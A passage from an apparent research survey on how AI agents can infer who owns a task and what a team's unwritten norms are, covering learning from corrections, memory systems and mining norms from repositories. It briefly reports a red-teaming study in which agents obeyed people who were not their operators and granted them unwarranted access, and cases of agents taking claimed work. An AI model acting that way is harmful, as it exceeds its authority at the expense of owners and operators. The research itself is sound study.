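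The agent would have to infer ownership from ordinary material such as chat messages, assignments and release notes. After each case, the researchers could ask the agent who owned the release. An agent that names Noor but obeys Karl has a different fault from one that never worked out that Noor was in charge, and a developer would need to correct them differently. People who work in such teams should supply the correct answers, because a researcher's guess about who ought to decide could be as arbitrary as the points for job titles.

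### People who are not the agent's operator

An agent in a benchmark is told who everyone is, but a live agent has to judge strangers' requests as they arrive. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and took part in group chats. The agents followed instructions from people who were not their operators, which in some cases gave those people access they should not have had. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail and reported individual cases, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how common they are in ordinary use.

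Whether an agent should act on a request depends on whether the person asking is entitled to decide about the thing it affects. That person can be someone other than the operator. If Ines runs the team's agent, then Marek, Joan and Noor are all outsiders by that definition, and they would find the agent useless if it answered only to her. Such an agent would also let Ines break Noor's freeze. Shapira and colleagues also warn against treating a displayed name as proof of identity, so an agent that knows Noor owns the release must still check that the message came from her.

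### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company replaced with a new version in October 2026, describes how its models should behave. It sorts instructions into five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from application developers, instructions from users, and guidelines, which context by itself can override. A higher level overrides a lower one, and within a level, a later message overrides an earlier one that it contradicts.

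That last rule suits one person who changes their mind, but it fits a team badly because all end users share one level. If Noor and Karl both write to the agent as users, then on a literal reading Karl's message on Thursday cancels Noor's freeze on Wednesday. The developer can prevent this by adding an instruction that only the release manager may lift a freeze, which no user could override. In effect, the developer would be writing the policy Π for the team.

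Under the 2025 version, text that a model reads through a tool, such as a web page or a file, also has no authority by default. This protects users from malicious instructions hidden in a page, but it also applies to a claim of ownership that the agent finds in an issue. Marek's "I'll take this" could still inform the agent's judgement about what Ines would want, but the agent would not have to follow it as an instruction unless someone with authority had told it to respect such claims.

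The October 2026 version seems to give these claims more support. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command, guidance on using context to understand what people intend, and a default of following relevant social norms. Under this version, models should also consider the circumstances of people affected by their work, which would include Marek when the agent works for Ines. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, such as Karl's request.

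How much this would protect Noor depends on how easily a user can override the default. Under the 2025 version, users could override many defaults by asking. If the same holds for social norms, the default would help when Karl hadn't thought about the freeze but would do little once he insisted. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model would learn little from them about difficult cases.

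Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a broader aim for its Claude models, which is to help both society and the people they work "with or on behalf of". An agent that Ines runs works on her behalf, but it works with Marek and Noor, so this wording covers them too. The introduction to the online edition adds that Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Being in charge of a release is such a concept, and a model that has learned it from human writing may recognise Noor's position without a numbered ranking. It would still have to learn from the team that she is in charge of the June release.

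## Inferring owners and rules from corrections

Noor's team has not written down everything she is in charge of, so an agent will sometimes learn that something is her responsibility only when somebody objects to what it has done. One objection can teach the agent a lot, but people usually leave most of the rule unsaid. The clearest worked example of a machine that infers the rest is a robot that Tan and colleagues taught to leave other people's things alone.

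### "Don't, that's Casey's!"

A cleaning robot reaches for a mug that nobody seems to be using, and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" According to Tan and colleagues, the speaker has told the robot three things:

- Casey owns the mug. This is an ownership claim, made here on Casey's behalf.
- The robot may not pick up this mug. This is a permission, or the refusal of one, for a single object.
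- The robot may not pick it up because Casey owns it. This is a rule, and it extends to Casey's other things.

People often supply only one of the three. "This is my desk" is a claim of ownership, and "Don't throw this wallet away" covers one object without giving a reason. If Marek writes "please leave this one" under an agent's pull request, the agent has to guess whether he is already fixing the bug or thinks nobody should.

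### What the robot keeps track of

The robot stores ownership claims, permissions and rules separately. For every object and every person it knows, it keeps a probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own something together. The robot also keeps a list of permissions for particular objects, which allows for exceptions, so it might be free to move all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil.

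The general rules only ever forbid things, and the robot assumes that it may do anything else. One of them looks like this:

`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

Such a rule can only be as certain as the robot's belief about who owns what. Suppose Alexis is the only person the robot knows, and it is 75 percent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis. The rule then forbids throwing the wallet away with a strength of 0.75. The robot's user sets how strong a rule must be for the robot to obey it. The robot leaves the wallet alone if this threshold is 0.7 and throws it away if the threshold is 0.8.

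The robot guesses who owns an object that nobody has mentioned from similar objects that people have claimed. It compares the objects' positions and colours, and how recently each person handled them.

### Learning a rule from examples

The robot treats each correction as an example of something forbidden or allowed, and revises its rules one example at a time. It has four procedures:

1. If someone forbids an act that the current rules allow, the robot starts from a rule that forbids the act on every object. It then tries adding conditions, such as "if it is red" or "if somebody owns it". It looks for a version that covers the new example and wrongly forbids as few allowed acts as possible.
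2. If someone allows an act that a rule forbids, the robot looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers this case and as few truly forbidden ones as possible. It then cuts that part out of the rule.
3. If someone states a prohibition outright, the robot narrows it to fit what people have already allowed, and then adds it.
4. If someone states that a kind of act is allowed, the robot narrows the statement to fit what people have forbidden, and cuts the result out of its existing rules.

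The last two procedures assume that speakers leave out details that the context supplies, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". They also assume that someone who meant everybody's stuff would not have said "my". The robot therefore narrows the rules it hears and never widens them.

Examples of allowed acts matter as much as prohibitions. In one demonstration, a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, learned that it must not pick up three blocks, all of which had owners. Those examples fitted both "never pick anything up" and "never pick up what somebody owns". Then a person let it pick up a block without an owner, which ruled out the broader rule, and the robot went on to refuse only owned blocks. In an office, people object when an agent oversteps but seldom write to say that a step was fine, so an agent that learned from their responses could easily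 become too timid.

### Twenty blocks and three owners

Tan and colleagues also tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three simulated people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn not to throw away anything with an owner, not to pick up the second person's blocks and not to collect red ones. It heard what was allowed for some of the blocks, and the researchers then measured how often its rules gave the right answer. These are averages over 100 trials:

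| Blocks the robot had heard about | Owners known for certain | Owners only 40 to 80% certain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3 percent.

A rule can predict well without being the right one. When the robot had little information or was unsure who owned what, it often learned rules that meant something quite different from the real ones. An agent in that position might learn "don't touch the billing folder" when the team's rule is "don't touch what Marek has claimed", and nobody would notice until Marek claimed something in another folder.

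In a second test, the robot had to clear all the blocks except the forbidden ones, and it received a correction after every mistake. When throwing blocks away, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot without rules. When collecting them, it again averaged 6.3, compared with 8.75. In the collecting task, the researchers told it who owned a block only if this affected what it was allowed to do, and it correctly identified just 34 percent of owners. An agent that people correct only about Marek's bugs would likewise learn little about who owns the other bugs.

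In another demonstration on the Baxter, a person reprimanded the robot with "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot finished clearing the table without touching that person's other red objects. When a second person told it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised. The second person then claimed to be the object's only owner, and the robot obeyed. An agent that accepted ownership claims this way would let Karl end Noor's code freeze by announcing that the release was his.

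### From a rebuke to a probability

The robot can also reason backwards. If it knows that owned objects are off limits, and somebody stops it from throwing something away, then the object probably has an owner. Bayes' rule turns this into a number:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{rebuke}) = \frac{P(\text{rebuke} \mid \text{owned}) \times P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{rebuke})}$$

*P*(owned) is the probability before the rebuke, and the robot computes the other two terms from its rules. Suppose its only rule forbids throwing away owned objects, and Alexis and Blake each have an independent 0.3 probability of owning a wallet. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 0.51. An order not to throw it away therefore raises each person's probability to 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59 percent. If the wallet were red and another rule already forbade throwing away red things, the order would leave both probabilities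 at 0.3.

Tan and colleagues published no figures showing how well this step works by itself. In their test, the robot received the corrections and the true owners of half the blocks. It identified the owners of the other half with about 90 percent accuracy, with or without the backward reasoning. They report that the robot also finds the right owners from corrections alone, but they omit those results.

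Colleagues are less consistent than simulated instructors. They let some violations pass, and they rebuke agents for other reasons too. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a task has an owner. If it has one, the agent's fix draws a rebuke with probability 0.9, and if not, with probability 0.1. One rebuke then raises the chance that the task has an owner to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

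The same arithmetic gives the effect of other reactions. All the inputs are invented:

| What the agent observes | Chance that the task has an owner |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| One rebuke | 0.79 |
| A second rebuke, from someone who had not seen the first | 0.97 |
| No rebuke, and people certainly saw the fix | 0.05 |
| No rebuke, and there was an even chance that anyone saw the fix | 0.20 |
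| One rebuke, but poor work draws one half the time even on free tasks | 0.44 |

If people look at only half of the agent's work, a rebuke is still equally strong evidence, because both of the chances in the formula are halved, but silence loses most of its value as evidence. In the block-clearing test, the robot treated silence as confirmation and stored its own guess as a new example. This was safe because the simulated instructor caught every mistake. In an office, the same approach would make an agent increasingly confident about work that nobody had checked.

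The last row is the common case of a reviewer who dislikes the code. An agent can often distinguish this from an objection about ownership by the wording, such as "this breaks refunds" rather than "you should have asked first."

A rebuke can also point to a rule that involves no owner. When Matplotlib's maintainers closed MJ Rathbun's pull request, nobody had claimed the issue, and they were keeping it for humans. An agent that only revised its beliefs about owners would have looked for someone who had claimed it. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide whether the robot should revise its rules or its beliefs about owners. If more than 10 percent of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its belief about who owns the object. They would have preferred to infer rules and owners together, but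 had no principled way to say beforehand how likely each possible rule was.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, apply Bayes' rule to the norms themselves. Their agents update the probability of each norm separately, because the number of combinations grows too fast to consider them all (20 possible norms make more than a million). The agents assume that everyone shares the same norms, and they compare what others do with what would have served those others best. Ines's restraint would count as evidence under this method, because she had ten free minutes and still left the tax bug alone. But these simulated agents can see everything that happens, whereas an agent in an office would rarely know that Ines had noticed the bug.

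### When a silent claim lapses

Time is evidence too. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how quickly a silent claim can lose its value. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who claim a task deliver it, after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of 10 days, and that the other 40 percent never do. If nothing has happened after *t* days, the chance that the claim is still live, meaning that the claimant will deliver, is

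$$P(\text{live}) = \frac{0.6\,e^{-t/10}}{0.6\,e^{-t/10} + 0.4}$$

The chance is 60 percent on the first day, 43 percent after a week, 27 percent after two weeks and 7 percent after 30 days. It falls because most people who were going to deliver would have done so by then.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the claimants are. If 90 percent of them deliver, a silent claim still has a 69 percent chance of being live after 14 days and a 31 percent chance after 30. No single waiting period can suit every project, so an agent would need to estimate claimants' reliability from the project's own records.

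Asking provides evidence faster than waiting. Suppose claimants who still mean to deliver answer 80 percent of messages, and those who have given up answer 10 percent. In the original model, one unanswered message on day 14 lowers the chance that the claimant still means to deliver from 27 percent to 8 percent, almost as far as another 16 days of silence would. Any reply raises that chance to 75 percent.

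The model predicts whether someone will deliver, which can differ from whether the group still respects their claim. The fishing crews on Jambudwip kept their spots all season, even after moving their nets away. A team might likewise let Marek keep a bug while he is on leave, though everyone knows he isn't working on it.

### Why tasks are harder than mugs

The robot could easily guess who owned each block in the simulation because each person's blocks lay close together. A task has a label, a reporter and some affected files instead of a location and colour, and the person who reported a bug is often not the one fixing it. Unlike a mug, a task can also turn out to be several. The tax bug, for example, may be three bugs with two owners.

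Recent robots rely more on how people use an object, and some of this carries over to tasks. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, built a robot that moves around an office and records who uses what. A language model then weighs how specific, frequent and recent each person's use has been, and names an owner or answers "shared" or "unknown". On a simulated office day, the system answered every ownership question correctly, but only 33 percent without its records of who used what. The nearest records for a task are edits, comments and assignments, which are easier to misread. Someone who drinks from a mug several times probably owns it, but people can correct commas in a document that belongs to someone else.

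The most recent user of an object is a poor guide to its owner, even at home. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a family of three with 34 objects. Naming the last user as the owner was always correct for objects that only the owner used, but it was correct for only 60 percent of those that others sometimes borrowed and 11 percent of those that several people used about equally. The researchers name this method after Tan and colleagues, but the earlier robot did much more than identify the last user.

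Their own system gives a language model each family member's role and a history of who used what, and it asks the family when unsure. It identified the owners of 98.8 percent of the objects, compared with 57.4 percent without questions. It needed about 28 questions for 34 objects, which a family might tolerate once. But a software project gets new issues every day, and its members would soon stop answering.

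### Language models and hidden norms

Unlike the earlier robot, a language model can at least read a rebuke and think about what it means. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out an unstated norm. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, where everyone except occasional violators follows a hidden norm. Whoever breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that models cannot know them from training. The types of norm are based partly on Schlager and Ostrom, and include norms about access to places and about who gets which seat.

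After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3 percent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7 percent of trials, so the main difficulty was discovering the norm. Opus 5 did worst, at 30.3 percent, on norms about allocating shared things, the type closest to ownership.

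The models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and hardly anything from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed at one point that nobody was allowed to move near a member of another group. It saw others do so 173 times without a penalty, but kept the belief until it received a penalty itself. This is a bad way to learn rules about what not to do, because most of the evidence for a rule like "leave claimed bugs alone" is people leaving claimed bugs alone. An agent that ignores this evidence has to take somebody's bug before it learns the rule.

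An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by learning from rebukes aimed at others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that everyone who sees or hears about a sanction can learn from it what the group expects. If Joan tells Karl off for changing the payment limit, an agent that reads the exchange can learn not to change it without first making the same mistake.

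Real sanctions are rarely as clear as a red X. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated group chats with hidden norms and counted how often each one backed down, apologised or changed its manner within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3 percent of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so 57.6 percent of the time. Across the models, direct criticism got such a response 80.4 percent of the time and mockery 61.4 percent. If Marek wrote, "Great, I was getting tired of doing my own job," a model might therefore miss that he was objecting.

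These rates may overstate what the models learned, because an apology counts even if the model then repeats the offence. On a stricter measure, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm less often after their first violation when they had seen more examples of the norm beforehand.

Some groups punish violators by ignoring them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) staged debates between models in which a newcomer received only "No response." unless it followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. The newcomer could not learn the norm from a record of the last ten debates, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a separate component that looked for the norm helped a great deal, but the newcomer then also copied other members' personal quirks. It kept doing so when the researchers capped answers at 200 words and gave members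 habits that used up much of that limit, such as starting with a sonnet. An agent might similarly notice that Marek assigns himself every bug he fixes and ends every comment with a joke, and adopt both habits.

### Making a correction last

An agent that has understood a correction may still ignore it in the next task. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that one programmer had given to coding agents over about two months. They then ran six models on new tasks where the same preferences applied:

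| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the preferences, written as rules | 55.0% |
| Rules with a stated scope, and a checker that applied them | 70.1% |

A checker can often verify whether an agent followed the programmer's preferences, which were about things like cleaning up files. To verify that an agent respected Marek's claim, the checker would need access to the issue and anything he had said in the chat.

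*The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get the scope of a rule wrong. Suppose Marek writes, "Leave the tax bug, I'm on it." The agent might record "do not touch tax code", which is too broad from the start. Or it might record his words accurately but still apply them to a different bug next month. Keeping the original message prevents the first error but not the second.

It also matters who gave the correction behind a rule. The system in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's *Decision Context* (2026) stores this with each rule. It followed past corrections 95 percent of the time across 71 scenarios, compared with 10 percent for an agent without memory, though the same team built the benchmark. When people's corrections conflict, the system follows the person who is asking now. If that person gave neither correction, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it applies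 neither rule.

This works well for preferences, such as which revenue figure an analyst wants to see, but for ownership it wrongly favours the person asking over the owner. If Marek has told the agent to leave his claimed bugs alone and Ines has told it to fix whatever it finds, the agent will fix Marek's bugs whenever Ines is the one asking. The system that Zhou and colleagues built has a similar weakness, because it reminds the agent that the current user's instructions outrank anything the agent has learned. Both systems would need to look up who owns the task before deciding whose rule applies.

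Vahdat and Vaezipoor also found that adding a one-sentence reason to a rule did not improve compliance and sometimes reduced it, because the model weighed the reason and occasionally overrode the rule. But the reason in "Don't, that's Casey's!" determines which cases the rule covers. A possible compromise is to use the reason to decide whether a rule applies, then give the agent only the instruction.

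A rule also belongs to the group in which somebody taught it. Some of the teams that Qadri and colleagues studied used one Team Agent, with a single memory, in several chats. One participant feared that what the agent learned among 20 people would surface in a space with 1,500. The participant was worried about private information, but norms could spread the same way. If an agent learned in a small team that anyone may fix anything, it would cause trouble by applying that rule in Marek's team, where people rely on "I'll take this".

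## Extracting a project's norms from its records

An agent that learns only from corrections has to break a norm before it can learn it. It could learn sooner from a project's records, because people have usually already argued about recurring questions, and open-source projects keep those arguments public. Researchers call the extraction of norms from such records norm mining.

### Mailing lists and bug reports

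Savarimuthu and Dam (2014), in *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories*, proposed a design for a system to extract a project's norms from its records. A year later Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues, in *Mining Software Repositories for Social Norms*, ran a mining tool on 31,574 emails that Python's developers sent to their mailing list between 2011 and 2013. In about 15 percent of the emails, people were voting on a proposed norm or agreeing to one. The tool extracted 3,751 norms.

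Dam and colleagues print five of these norms, and one is close to an ownership norm. It lets core developers submit small fixes without the otherwise mandatory code review, which gives them standing that other contributors lack. Another freezes an interface's code after a release, much as Noor froze the code before hers. The other three cover documentation, admission to a mentoring programme, and keeping security problems out of public channels until there is a fix. Core developers proposed the overwhelming majority of the norms.

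The total of 3,751 norms is hard to trust. It is about four norms for every five emails about votes or agreement, and Dam and colleagues do not report checking how many were real. Many may have been single decisions not meant as standing rules.

Written rules alone are not a reliable guide to a project's norms. In the same paper, Dam and colleagues count a convention as a norm only once people sanction those who break it. They ran an automatic checker for 15 Java coding conventions on three well-known projects and found 147,268 violations in one of them, Glassfish. Another, ArgoUML, had 10,004 violations, but only four broke the convention against importing everything in a package at once. Its developers apparently cared about that convention and not about several others.

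*Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms* (Avery, Dam and colleagues, 2016) presents Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from bug reports. It scores every sentence in a report and picks the one most likely to express an expectation, giving higher scores to long, early sentences that resemble the report's title and contain a word like "should". A classifier then labels the sentence as describing something the software fails to do, something it does but must not, or a request for the future. Finally, the tool breaks the sentence into a subject, a verb, an object and any condition. One norm it extracted was that Ant, a tool for building Java programs, should regenerate certain copies if a particular file changes.

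On reports about Ant, about three-quarters of the classifier's labels were right (a precision of 0.73), and it found about three-quarters of the cases (a recall of 0.74). The last step lost most of those cases, and recall fell to 0.15. The tool produced 33 complete norms from 178 reports, 25 of them correct. The rules for picking a sentence also suited Ant's way of writing reports, and their accuracy dropped from 0.83 on Ant to 0.45 on reports about Eclipse, another programming tool.

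Nearly all the norms that Avery and colleagues recovered were about the software rather than how people should treat one another. This is unsurprising, since people file bug reports to complain about programs. Early trials on a mailing list did yield interpersonal norms.

### How RepoNorm finds and checks a norm

Language models can read far messier text than these tools could. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents RepoNorm, which uses a model to collect a project's norms before anyone gives the agent a task.

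They show why this matters with an example from Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates such as web pages. Jinja's contribution guide requires every code change to include an entry in the changelog, a list of changes for users. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of the library's functions. It wrote tests, updated the documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but it did not add a changelog entry, which the task description had not mentioned.

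RepoNorm stores each norm in four parts:

$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

Here *r* is the rule, *s* is its scope (the files it governs), *c* is the condition under which it applies, and *e* is any exception. For example, in the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", the rule is to use pytest (a testing tool), the scope is the folder of tests, the condition is that someone is adding a new test, and there is no exception.

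RepoNorm scans a project's guides, settings and automated workflows, and a model turns their statements into candidate norms, each with a supporting quotation. The software checks that the quotation appears in the source, and a separate model call checks that the candidate doesn't go further than the text. For example, a candidate that required pytest for all existing tests would fail the second check if the text didn't require that, even if the quotation was accurate.

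**Inferring norms from the code.** Some conventions exist only in what developers have repeatedly done. In Jinja, for example, filters are small functions that transform a value. The filter `first` returns the first item of a list, or a special user-configurable "undefined" value if the list is empty. The filter `random` also returns "undefined" for an empty list. From these two filters, RepoNorm hypothesizes that every filter that reduces a list to one value returns "undefined" when the list is empty.

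RepoNorm then looks for counterexamples. It lists the functions in the file that contains the filters, and a model labels each one it inspects as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support it, but `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list, and `join` returns an empty piece of text. RepoNorm may revise a hypothesis once at this stage, and it narrows this one to filters that select an item from the list, which excludes `sum` and `join`. Because `min` and `max` share a helper function, it does not count them as independent evidence.

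**Checking the history.** RepoNorm can check specific details about a candidate norm in Git, the system that records every change to the code. In this case, Jinja's developers had once moved a second version of `first` into the same file, and RepoNorm can check whether the empty-list behaviour survived the move, which it did. History can support a norm or raise doubts about it, but RepoNorm never accepts or rejects a norm on historical evidence alone. It marks each candidate as accepted, rejected or in need of review. For example, it would reject a rule that `sum` must return "undefined", because the current code contradicts it.

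The agent receives the accepted norms as a folder of text files, arranged by the part of the code they govern. Before it edits the filters, it can open the text file that covers them and read the norm, its limits and the supporting code. Each norm is also labeled by strength. "Required" and "recommended" norms are based on explicit statements or enforced settings, while "observed" norms, such as the one about empty lists, are based only on practice.

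### What RepoNorm improved

He and colleagues tested the norms on RepoNormBench, a set of 121 programming tasks from six Python projects, with 160 reference norms and automatic checks for them. Three models did every task with and without RepoNorm's files. For each task, the researchers calculated the share of applicable norms that the agent's solution followed, and then averaged over tasks:

| Norms counted | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
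|---|---|---|---|
| All, without RepoNorm | 65.6% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| All, with RepoNorm | 72.6% | 68.7% | 63.4% |
| Contribution requirements, without | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Contribution requirements, with | 49.2% | 43.4% | 33.3% |

In relative terms, overall compliance rose by 7.42 to 10.77 percent, depending on the model. Compliance with contribution requirements, such as adding tests, documentation and changelog entries, rose by 31.64 to 45.44 percent. Even when given the norms, the agents failed to meet more than half of these requirements. Compliance with norms about the program's behaviour changed little, and two of the models already followed about 95 percent of them. For comparison, the researchers also tested automatically written documentation about the code, which changed overall compliance by less than 3 percent in either direction.

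The share of tasks on which the agents passed all the functional tests also rose with RepoNorm, by 5.79 to 9.09 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Few solutions both passed the functional tests and followed every applicable norm. The best model did so on 10 of the 121 tasks, up from 4 without RepoNorm.

Most of the norms RepoNorm extracted were correct, but it missed many others. GPT-6 Astra judged 86 percent of 300 sampled entries correct in every detail, and human reviewers largely agreed with its judgments on a smaller sample. The accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms (22 percent). When an automated reviewer accepted more of the doubtful candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5 percent, but precision fell to 75 percent. All six projects were fairly small, and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

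All these norms govern how people write and submit code. The benchmark sorts them into eleven categories, including tests, style and compatibility, but none of the categories covers who may do the work. An agent could follow all 160 norms and still fix the bug that Marek had claimed.

### The same method applied to ownership

He and colleagues do not test their method on ownership norms, so extending it to them is speculative. The four-part form, at least, carries over easily:

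| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Do not start work on the issue |
| Scope | Issues in the project's public list |
| Condition | Someone else claimed the issue within the last two weeks |
| Exception | The claimant agrees |

Evidence of ownership norms would have to come from comment threads, assignments, reverts and review histories, because source code does not record whether anyone asked first. RepoNorm tests a hypothesis about filters on the functions in one file, but to test the two-week norm it would need every issue that one person had claimed and another had then started on or asked about.

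Several things in those records would support the norm. A maintainer may have told a second volunteer that someone was already working on the issue, or closed the volunteer's pull request for that reason. Newcomers may have asked the claimant before starting. A bot that removes assignments after two weeks of inactivity would be even better evidence, because someone had to choose the two-week limit.

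Other records would count against the norm. Maintainers may have merged a rival fix on the fifth day without the claimant complaining. Newcomers may still ask permission after a month, which would suggest that claims last longer than two weeks. If people correct spelling mistakes in claimed issues without asking, the norm would need a narrower scope. Matplotlib's contributing guide, under which only a pull request claims an issue, would contradict any version of the norm that counted comments as claims.

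Violations need different treatment from RepoNorm's counterexamples. A filter that behaves differently from the others weakens the supposed convention. But if someone takes a claimed issue and three people object, the violation is good evidence that the norm exists. A miner therefore has to check how people responded. If no one did, the claimant may have agreed in a private message, and the case should count as unclear.

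Restraint remains hard to observe, a problem that Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, also notes in norm-mining methods that rely on watching others. A project's records offer a partial way round it, because a miner can compare how often people start on claimed and unclaimed issues. Suppose it found these invented figures:

| State of the issue | Pull requests by people other than the claimant, per 1,000 days open | Share that drew an objection |
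|---|---|---|
| Unclaimed | 30 | 3% |
| Claimed 1 to 14 days ago | 4 | 80% |
| Claimed 15 to 28 days ago | 19 | 20% |
| Claimed more than 28 days ago | 26 | 10% |

The low rate in the first two weeks suggests that people are holding back, although nobody has written that they are. Most of the restraint ends in the third week, when objections also become rare. The difference could have another cause, such as claimants choosing issues that few others can solve, so the miner should compare issues of the same kind. It should also check whether a progress report restarts the two weeks.

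Five objections from the same maintainer may express one person's opinion, just as `min` and `max` owe their behaviour to one helper function in RepoNorm's caution about shared code. As with live rebukes, the miner must also separate objections about ownership from complaints about the code, so it has to read both the revert and the explanation for it.

Review histories could help show who decides. If Joan approved every change to the payment limit for two years, the decision may be hers, or she may have been the only reviewer available. Her reactions to changes merged without her could help distinguish the two. An objection would suggest that the decision was hers, while a thank-you would suggest that she had only been helping out.

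Delivery would also have to change, because an ownership norm has to reach the agent before it picks a task, posts a reply or merges a change. RepoNorm arranges its norms by file, so an agent might read about claims only after it had chosen an issue and opened the code. A file prepared last month can tell the agent to check for claims, but the agent must look at the issue itself to learn that Marek claimed the bug this morning.

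### What projects write down about claims

A miner could skip much of this work if projects wrote their ownership norms down. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects for their main AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files. Of these projects, 26.3 percent had at least one of the files, as did 59.6 percent of those with the most stars. Language models divided the files into 341,852 statements and sorted them by subject.

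Rules about code conventions appeared in 74.4 percent of the projects with such files, and rules about version control and collaboration in 58.0 percent. Zarzycki reports no categories about claiming an issue, assignment or who decides; the closest are about pull requests. Among 1,345 files with rules about pull-request descriptions, 23.3 percent required a link to a related issue or pull request. That link would help someone mining the records connect a fix to a claim, but requiring it doesn't require an agent to respect the claim. Another 8.5 percent set requirements for how an agent creates a pull request or whether it may do so.

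Some rules about claims may have been counted under broader categories. Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models on the broad subject area only 43 to 50 percent of the time, so the categories are rough. Still, Shanto and colleagues also found that ownership and contacts were the rarest subject in instruction files.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on the use of AI by six subjects, including disclosure and accountability. None of the six covers how work is claimed or assigned. The policies came mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it. Two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing and understanding the code.

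These policies do use the word "ownership", but in another sense. The Python library Requests tells contributors who use AI to "take full ownership of every line". This makes them responsible for their code but doesn't give them a right to the task. A miner that searched for the word would collect many such rules but little information about Marek's bug.

A few policies do restrict who may start what, usually to reduce the number of poor submissions:

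- Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires the team's approval in an issue before anyone submits a significant change.
- Kilo Code, a coding assistant, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once, which also limits how many tasks one person's agents can occupy.
- Two changes in the policies' edit histories closed easy issues with instructions to AI, much as Matplotlib reserves its good first issues for humans.
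- Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

Vitest comes closest to a written rule on when a claim lapses, since a submission there expires when nobody takes responsibility for it. Such rules are rare. Of the 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions that Hora and colleagues counted, only six required prior approval and three limited the number of pull requests. Twenty-six banned autonomous agents altogether. Those bans stop an agent from taking an issue, but a person using AI must still work out whether someone has already claimed it.

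### Whether writing a norm down distorts it

People may have good reasons for leaving these norms unwritten. If a team writes that claims last two weeks, an agent may take over a bug on the fifteenth day after Marek claimed it, while he is at a funeral. His colleagues would have waited, even without knowing the time limit. The two-week limit only summarizes many separate judgments about who had claimed what and why they had gone quiet.

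Mining also risks turning a habit into a rule. If nobody else edits Joan's files because the code is unpleasant to work on, a miner might record that "only Joan may edit these files", which would give her a right she never wanted. If agents then followed the rule, the next round of mining would find even fewer outside edits and treat the rule as better supported. A miner should therefore exclude behaviour that results from norms it has already recorded. It would also tend to record the views of people who post a lot.

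Projects revise their written norms. Dam and colleagues describe a life cycle in which a community forms a convention, writes it down, monitors and enforces it, and arguments about enforcement can lead people to change it. Zarzycki found that 81.8 percent of projects with instruction files had edited them after creating them. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 separate AI policy files, nearly all created in 2026, and found that projects had already revised half of them.

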